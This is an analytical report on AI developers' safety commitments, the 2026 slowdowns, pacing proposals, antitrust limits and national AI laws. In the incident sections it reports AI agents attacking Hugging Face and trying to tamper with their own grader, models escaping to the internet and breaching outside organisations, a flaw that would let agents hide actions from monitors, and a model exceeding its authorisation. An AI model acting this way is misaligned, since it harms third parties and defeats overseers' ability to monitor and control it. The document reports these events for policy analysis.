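| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a safety framework by June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. The reviewers told Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full framework.

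These don't seem to be the only gaps. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted 12 companies with frameworks in early 2026, including Anthropic, so at least four of the first 16 Seoul signatories had none. Some of those may not build frontier models. Still, the practice has spread since September 2023, when only one company had a framework.

The grades are less useful than the count for judging whether companies kept their commitments. The experts graded against absolute standards, so a company can fail without having promised anything. Each expert also chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C since the previous edition may not mean much, because the institute added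 two indicators and a panel member.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four companies with the highest overall grades, have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger points. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

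### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some companies made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Williams and Freund trace one such clause, which broadened over successive versions of Anthropic's policy. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 it could loosen them if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

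The later clause covers ordinary competition. This clause makes sense for a player in a stag hunt, who does best by copying the other side. But if several developers adopt clauses like this, the least careful one can release all the others from their promises. Developers can also release each other by mistake, since each must guess at safeguards its rivals mostly keep secret.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had implied that it would stop training or releasing models if it couldn't keep their risks acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do, such as keeping its ASL-3 safeguards, from what it recommends for the whole industry. Stronger protection against theft by governments is now only a recommendation.

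Under the new version, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. For now, it defines this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay as needed to show that it has contained catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
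- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if the race is close and one competitor is careless. The models of races predict the most danger in that case, and Anthropic gives it as the reason for the change.

This threshold may already be relevant, since METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year. The estimate doesn't establish whether the company has crossed the threshold, because the policy uses an older baseline and counts AI capabilities as a whole, so the answer could depend heavily on the policy's wording.

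### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

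Anthropic also argues that one company alone may be unable to achieve some of the safeguards its old policy pointed towards. It cites the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Meanwhile, federal politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced an expensive pause.

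In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such commitment by an AI company worthless. He also asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

The timing of one change supports the critics. The old policy required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of any model that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. In the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) judged on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach this threshold, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new version of the policy removed the threshold, leaving only a higher one for automated research. Anthropic did publish a report on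 the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its new, regular Risk Reports may include some of what the detailed case would have covered.

Williams and Freund were also critical at first. They argue that the old pledge made it embarrassing to release a dangerous model, and that a report admitting high risk while defending the release won't cause the same outcry. They later viewed the change more favourably, mainly because the Risk Reports and a new public list of safety goals make Anthropic more open, which they think helps to compensate for it. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If it wouldn't have, they prefer that it admitted the problem in advance rather than using its escape clause when the time came.

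That defence is reasonable, but it is also a major concession. Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at what it calls reasonable cost, and it rewrote the more expensive requirements before they fell due. The developer with the best grades in the Index therefore kept its less expensive promises and decided that it couldn't bind itself to the rest alone. Anthropic can still pause without the pledge, but rivals and governments can't count on it in advance. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 the company delayed early training of its next model by six weeks.

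### What happens inside the companies

Published documents are good evidence of what a company has promised and when it changed the promise, but much weaker evidence of what its staff do. The Future of Life Institute concedes it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Only five of the nine developers answered its questionnaire.

Some failures to keep commitments become public only because someone discloses them. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers agreed to allow testing of their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

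Other failures are known because the company disclosed them. In October 2024 Anthropic listed several lapses under its first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. The second lapse is more serious because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, and an outsider could not have noticed it. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. To avoid rushed work, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, a change an outsider could have noticed.

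Anthropic's new policy promises more openness, including Risk Reports every three to six months that also cover some models it uses only internally. But Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information a safety researcher would need. Anthropic's own leaders and oversight bodies decide whether both conditions apply. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of those bodies, has also been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers.

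Anthropic's new safety goals are not binding, and the company grades its own progress. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic met one goal in October, nearly three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The claim may well be true, but Anthropic set the goal and assessed the result itself, so a rival developer or a foreign government would have to take its word for it. The self-policing agreement that Anthropic and other companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is also voluntary.

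California, New York and the European Union nonetheless now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic traces these rules partly to the companies' voluntary frameworks, as do Williams and Freund. This is good evidence that company action can shape national law. Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act together. It now says this mostly didn't happen, because the test results were too uncertain to convince anyone else.

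## What happened when developers slowed down in 2026, and why they turned to governments

Ambiguous test results had failed to bring companies and governments together, but clearer evidence came in July 2026, when AI agents from one company broke into another. Over the next five months, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed or stopped parts of their work more than once, and both asked for limits that would also apply to their rivals. These cases are the most direct evidence on whether one company's restraint makes wider limits more likely. But there are only a handful of cases, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies.

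### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies considering joint limits, about 95% of the roughly 1,200 agents ran an unreleased OpenAI research model. Hundreds of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and tried to tamper with the system grading them.

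Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, as Amodei accepts. But OpenAI then reviewed what else its agents had been doing, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research also found several weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

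Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in July. Its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Amodei therefore wants every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

*Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), a column in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, objects that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards for the test, and that Amodei never explains how he gets from this incident to agents taking over the internet within a year. These objections are a fair criticism of the forecast, but they do less to excuse OpenAI, which meant to keep the agents isolated even with those safeguards off and failed.

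### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI first paused some of its work in the summer. Holland & Knight report that it paused work on its next model, Astra, and reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks), and slowed its other development. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in training meant for deployment. The company held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to AFP, so the interruption probably delayed it by weeks rather than months.

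The next pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much popular web software. OpenAI patched its systems and warned the makers of the affected software. Amodei had asked of early pause proposals what developers would do with the extra time, and this security work was a good answer.

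The pause was less useful as a signal to others. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. A rival that had paused in response, and had no other source of information, could have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI restarted.

Anthropic, for one, didn't hold back its products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause.

In late September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. A developer that shelves a release protects the public from misuse of the model and loses sales, but it can still use the model for research. Shelving a release therefore does little to slow recursive self-improvement unless the developer also restricts internal use.

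### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic first slowed down after its own breaches and the one at OpenAI. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks.

On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's second slowdown, which moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Scripps News reports that Anthropic is using the time to move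 technical staff to safety work and to build computing systems that better protect model weights.

Along with the delay, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It also introduced a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that period, it won't use the model for research on more capable successors, though safety research is exempt.

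Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay. By his account, the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. On his figures, the delay could use up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China, and nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. The actual loss may be smaller, because starting later may not delay the finish by as much.

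Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software developer, raises the harder problem that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, listing it among the risks to investors. That disclosure makes the delay more believable, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, but it also means the November announcement partly repeated public information. Anthropic had released two updated models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

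The share price isn't clear evidence about the cost either. It rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have been alarmed, but some funds had to buy the stock because a major index was adding it at the close of trading that day.

Google carried on, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). One of its executives had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

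The 14-day rule is the most informative of these measures, because Amodei also wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is therefore willing to wait alone for about a sixth to a quarter of the time it says it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. A company in a stag hunt would behave this way, but so would one that wanted credit for caution while giving up little, and outsiders can't easily tell the two apart.

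### The employees' letter and the three steps

Many of the people doing this work had already asked the US government for help. The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, before most of the slowdowns, and its signatories include senior scientists at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. It called on the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", so that the option would exist if the world needed it. It did not call for an immediate slowdown.

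They asked for an international effort sponsored by the US government, without company action and national law having to come first. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, said that pacing works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

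Amodei's essay of 12 September puts the company first. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, points out that this was a change of mind. In January Amodei had thought a slowdown fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on without limits if democracies held back. By September he had a plan with three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company lets outside experts work inside it. As well as checking its promises, they report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
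2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Holland & Knight suggest what such a limit might look like: a model that can break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety checks before its developer went any further. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, or the use of AI to improve AI.
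3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

Within a day, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, matched Anthropic's commitment to the first step. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the wider proposal within hours.

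The speed of that response is encouraging, but the first step is also the easiest, because a company can give evaluators access and keep training at full speed. Rivals readily copied Anthropic's promise of access, but Google kept releasing models while OpenAI and then Anthropic held back. The evidence from 2026 suggests that one company's example can lead others to adopt a practice that requires little of them, but there is no good sign yet that it can persuade them to slow down.

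### Why start with companies

Companies can act quickly, which is the simplest reason to start with them. No legislature could have stopped a training run as fast as OpenAI did in September. Karnofsky (2024) makes this argument more fully in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He thinks a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades of research, and that rules written before then could be badly designed. He wants companies to try rough safety practices early, notice what goes wrong and keep revising. Critics should then pay less attention to how rigorous a policy looks and more to whether the company updates it and settles the questions it left open. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, so he has a stake in this approach, although the two-year record of safety frameworks gives it some support.

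A company can also prove that a practice is workable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this part of a "Race to the Top", which he thinks works by putting pressure on other companies. When one of Anthropic's safety practices attracts a new hire, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. Customers and journalists sometimes exert the same kind of pressure.

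There is some evidence for this beyond his own account. The voluntary accord that developers signed at the White House in late September, less than three weeks after Anthropic's promise, encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluators. But Amodei admits that leading the field, which gives a company more influence over others, also speeds everyone up. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, adds that job candidates may praise a safety practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much recruits care about it.

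Access is probably the best of the three reasons. A government can't enforce a limit on the pace of research if nobody independent can see the research. Embedded evaluators could provide that independent view before any law requires it, and Amodei calls them the key to verifying any later commitment. Outsiders with internal access have already produced the estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled and the list of weaknesses at OpenAI. If companies, evaluators and officials learn now how such access should work, a later law can build on what they learn.

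So far, evaluators have less access than the companies promised. Mowshowitz welcomes what Anthropic and OpenAI have done but says neither gives evaluators the full access an employee has. Even a well-meaning company has trade secrets, and protecting them from a visitor is expensive and annoying. An inspector from a foreign government would presumably get less access.

### The case against letting companies lead

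In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that every part of the plan happens to benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revise any part that gets in its way. When Amodei published the first essay, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf thinks he was not worried enough to delay the sale. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, which gives some support to the objection that it can revise its commitments.

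Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn far less than the engineers they work beside, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn as much, the money will come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf thinks the result would resemble the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts Andersen approved.

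Later events partly bear him out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation co-founded by Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president. None of this shows that METR softens its findings. In November it found that Anthropic was accelerating sharply, which was inconvenient for a company about to sell shares. The arrangement is weak because Anthropic invited the evaluators in and, without a law, can ask them to leave.

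Other critics think the companies want rules to hold back their competitors. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and the Il Foglio columnist sees it in Anthropic's plan to accept a constraint and then ask governments to impose it on everyone else. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an American opinion piece, argues that an audit costs roughly the same for any company, so a large one can absorb the cost and a start-up may not be able to, while legal liability for harm grows with what a product does. The writer finds it telling that Amodei asked for audits in his September essay but didn't mention liability.

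Amodei answered that point in November. He wrote that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause even if they comply with safety legislation, and that American states should mostly stay free to pass stricter laws. He added that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Those positions are hard to reconcile with the idea that he mainly wants protection from competition. The cost argument also depends on which models a law covers. A rule that covers only the most capable models would not affect most start-ups until they reached the frontier, and by then they would need a great deal of money anyway. Still, companies that help to decide which models are covered can benefit from the result.

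Letting companies go first could also delay binding law. Legislators may feel less urgency if developers seem to be dealing with the problem, and Karpf notes that existing powers are going unused in the meantime. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency. She argues that the agency could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies responsible for harm. Nobody can observe what legislators would have done without voluntary promises, so it is hard to establish how far those promises have delayed any law. In California and New York, legislation came after company frameworks.

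Mowshowitz raises a subtler objection about the quality of such laws. He finds the risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI valuable, and often embarrassing for the companies that publish them. But he can't see how a law could require such reports without letting a reluctant developer comply with an empty one. Anthropic itself wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept another as its actual policy. He has the same worry about testing. The major developers already test their models before release and let outsiders test them too, so a law requiring tests would change little unless it also specified what happens when a model fails. A practice that works because a company believes in it may therefore lose much of its value when the law requires it.

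### Why competition law gets in the way

Companies that agree among themselves to slow down risk breaking American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal whatever their effects, including price fixing and deals between competitors to restrict output. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

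An agreement among rivals to improve their models more slowly looks a lot like a restriction on output. If a court decided that restricting output was the agreement's only purpose, Holland & Knight think even a compelling safety argument would be unlikely to save it. The companies would have a better chance under the rule of reason, but the court would then look for benefits to competition, and a lower risk of catastrophe may not count as one.

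The legal risk of a deal depends on its wording. The law firm Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement to "collectively slow capability development" with one to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but it doesn't give companies the assurance that pacing requires, that the others will slow down too. An American statute on joint research gives companies partial protection, and the firm suggests that they involve the government or ask Congress for an explicit exemption.

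Official guidance has not helped. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that in December 2024 the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Trump administration took comments on new ones from early 2026 until May, but had not issued them when the newsletter appeared.

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* had already proposed a scheme in which developers would pause together after a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities. Any such scheme needs competitors to make promises to each other about their research, which makes the Sherman Act relevant.

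Amodei proposes that the government mediate the discussions or waive the antitrust rules. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to stop pretending that they needed the law suspended "so you can form a cartel", according to Townhall. Sacks is right that a company doesn't need a waiver to slow down on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic both showed. A waiver matters for mutual promises, which make restraint worthwhile in a stag hunt.

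Competition law therefore explains much of the order of Amodei's steps. A company can take the first step today because it can admit evaluators without consulting anyone. The second step requires competitors to discuss how fast each will move, which is legally dangerous unless a government is involved. If a legislature sets the limit instead, the companies don't have to agree on anything.

### Agreement among companies or a limit in law

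By the end of November, the two companies that had slowed down wanted different things. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published by Altman and Greg Brockman on 30 November, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improved. The first threshold would concern whether people can still reliably monitor what a model does. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be cautious without losing ground.

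OpenAI would measure progress partly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and has promised to publish its own figures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who put forward the idea on 22 November, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI also calculates its figures from internal code that outsiders can't check. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the Spanish-language report that provides these details, adds that OpenAI gives governments no specific role. The proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

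An agreement of this sort among companies could violate the Sherman Act. Even if it were legal, it would have the same weakness as the Seoul commitments, where some signatories missed the deadline and faced little consequence. Anthropic wants legislation instead, including government power to block the training or release of a model whose safeguards haven't kept up with its abilities. Amodei gave the main reason in September, when he wrote that regulation also covers companies "who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

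Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, suggested in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. In his view, each developer can decide for itself when a model is ready. That could work for faults that a developer notices before release and would be harmed by ignoring. It is less convincing for the risks that worried Meta's own chief scientist enough to sign the employees' letter, because delaying its own model does not protect a developer from others that go ahead.

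Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, thinks the regulator is the plan's weak point, Freedom Bunker reports. He argues that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but not at all about the officials who could switch it off. His concern applies more strongly to a single national agency than to a system in which courts, states and several evaluators can check one another.

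The sharpest disagreement about scope comes from people who think Amodei's coalition is too small. *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a Toda Peace Institute response to an earlier essay of his, argues that risks on the scale he describes call for a United Nations process on verification, with the most exposed countries helping to set the standards. This process would include governments that Amodei leaves until his third step, but it would take time that he doesn't think the world has. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has accepted a limit on the pace of AI development, and for now only individual legislatures and the European Union have passed binding rules on frontier developers.

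## What national laws require, and where their reach ends

The laws that bind frontier developers mostly require them to test their models, explain how they manage risk and report serious incidents. None of the main laws in Europe, the United States or China expressly lets an official stop a training run because the resulting model would be too capable.

### The rules in force

Several laws use a compute threshold to determine which models they cover. Compute here means the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, that a developer uses to train a model.

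| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Putting a general-purpose model on the EU market, with stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP | For the riskiest models: evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
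| **California SB 53** | Training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents within 15 days; large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Close to California's | Close to California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
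| **China's Interim Measures on generative AI** | Offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Follow rules on content and training data; services that could sway public opinion also need a security assessment and must register their algorithms | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws | August 2023 |

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined $600 million in Europe but $1 million for a violation in California. The smaller fine is unlikely to change a decision about a model that might earn billions, although the company could still lose customers if it were publicly found to have broken the law.

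Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups it with the California and New York laws as "transparency legislation", which Anthropic supported because the risks were still too unclear for stricter rules. The plan was to use what developers disclosed to design more precise laws later.

Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a developer that obtained it would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. Amodei, who wants companies to stay liable, now opposes offering this kind of legal protection in return for certification.

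### What these laws can stop

The European Union has the strongest powers over a finished model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. China's regulators can also suspend a service. Both powers apply to what a company offers customers, and both sets of rules largely exempt earlier research. A developer could therefore train a model that no European or Chinese regulator would allow it to sell, and use that model internally to build the next one.

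California comes closer to covering internal use. Large developers must send the state's emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This requirement gives officials some warning about automated research but no power to halt it.

SB 53 can turn a company's promise into a legal duty, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. If the framework included a promise to pause, the developer could be fined for breaking it. But the developer can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. It also has an incentive to promise little, which may be why Anthropic wrote a separate framework for California.

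The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing, though not from training, any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's law.

All these laws may slow development a little, but a company that finishes its tests quickly can train its next model as soon as it likes.

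### How a national law reaches abroad

A government can regulate a foreign developer by setting conditions for access to its market. The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company trained it. An American developer must therefore comply or give up its European customers. Training a separate model for Europe would be expensive, so some European requirements are likely to improve the version that everyone else uses. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect".

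Making market access conditional on safety rules works best for precautions that a company can't easily confine to one region, such as protecting model weights from theft. It works less well when a company can simply leave a product out. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer the European Union its next models that handled both images and text, because it found the rules there too unpredictable. Europeans went without the models, and Meta kept developing them. Several states acting together could make leaving more expensive, but only for a developer that wants their customers.

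The threat of losing market access is especially weak between the United States and China. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so Beijing can't threaten to exclude them. Chinese developers have more to lose abroad, but a model trained and used only inside China never enters a foreign market, and neither does an American model that its developer keeps for its own research. Recursive self-improvement could happen largely inside companies, where foreign governments can't influence it by restricting market access.

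Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, create another gap. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, after the company said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still download the weights and run them on their own computers. A regulator can fine a developer that publishes dangerous weights if the developer has money or staff the regulator can reach, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

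Governments can also restrict the resources foreign developers need for training. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off remote access from China to data centres. He argues that the resulting lead would give American companies room to be more careful. Export controls can affect training that market rules don't cover, but they only limit how much compute a foreign developer has and don't require the developer to use it safely. A government under such controls also has little reason to welcome inspectors from the country that imposed them.

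### The White House accord

The United States has no federal law of this kind. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government would examine frontier models before release, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Three months later, the administration still had not published the framework for these reviews, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged it to do so. Other countries could hardly rely on the reviews without knowing their terms.

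On 29 September Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text commits each company to four layers of checks, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length:

1. Controls that monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training as well as deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
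2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

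The first layer is wider than many existing rules because it covers training. The third is vaguer. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor or test method, so each company can choose its own. The accord has no legal force of its own, and none of the four layers limits how capable a model may be or how soon a company may start training another.

Breaking the Joint Commitment could still have legal consequences. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks its public promise. The libertarian think tank likes this combination of flexibility and enforcement but complains that the text doesn't make clear when the government may intervene. The threat seems strongest against an obvious breach, such as never hiring an auditor. It would be much harder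 to prove that a company's controls were not "robust".

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's earlier proposal treated frontier models like aircraft, which regulators test before allowing them to fly. Developers would have had to submit models above a compute threshold to outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could then have blocked or reversed a release.

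His November essay adds power over what happens before release. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes five principles for a law that would cover only frontier companies:

1. *Risk assessments.* Companies assess the risk whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and they report serious incidents.
2. *Tests and audits.* Government agencies or licensed outsiders carry them out. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
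3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. *A waiting period.* For 60 to 90 days, a company can't use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models. Safety work is exempt, and an agency can extend the wait.
5. *Pacing.* Regulators can block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, but proposes no figures.

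The fourth principle most directly addresses recursive self-improvement. If each new model has to wait 90 days before it can help build the next, a developer can complete at most four such steps a year, even if training takes no time. With a 60-day wait, the maximum is six. If the law applied to every cycle, a fixed wait would also rule out the ever-shorter cycles that Ord's runaway growth requires.

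The plan would still allow very fast progress. If each step doubled the quality of AI software, four steps would multiply it by 16 and six by 64. Three months of training before each 90-day wait would reduce the maximum to about two steps a year, or a fourfold gain. Developers could also keep using older models for research during the wait. These figures are illustrative, but they give some support to Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, who said nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams (2026).

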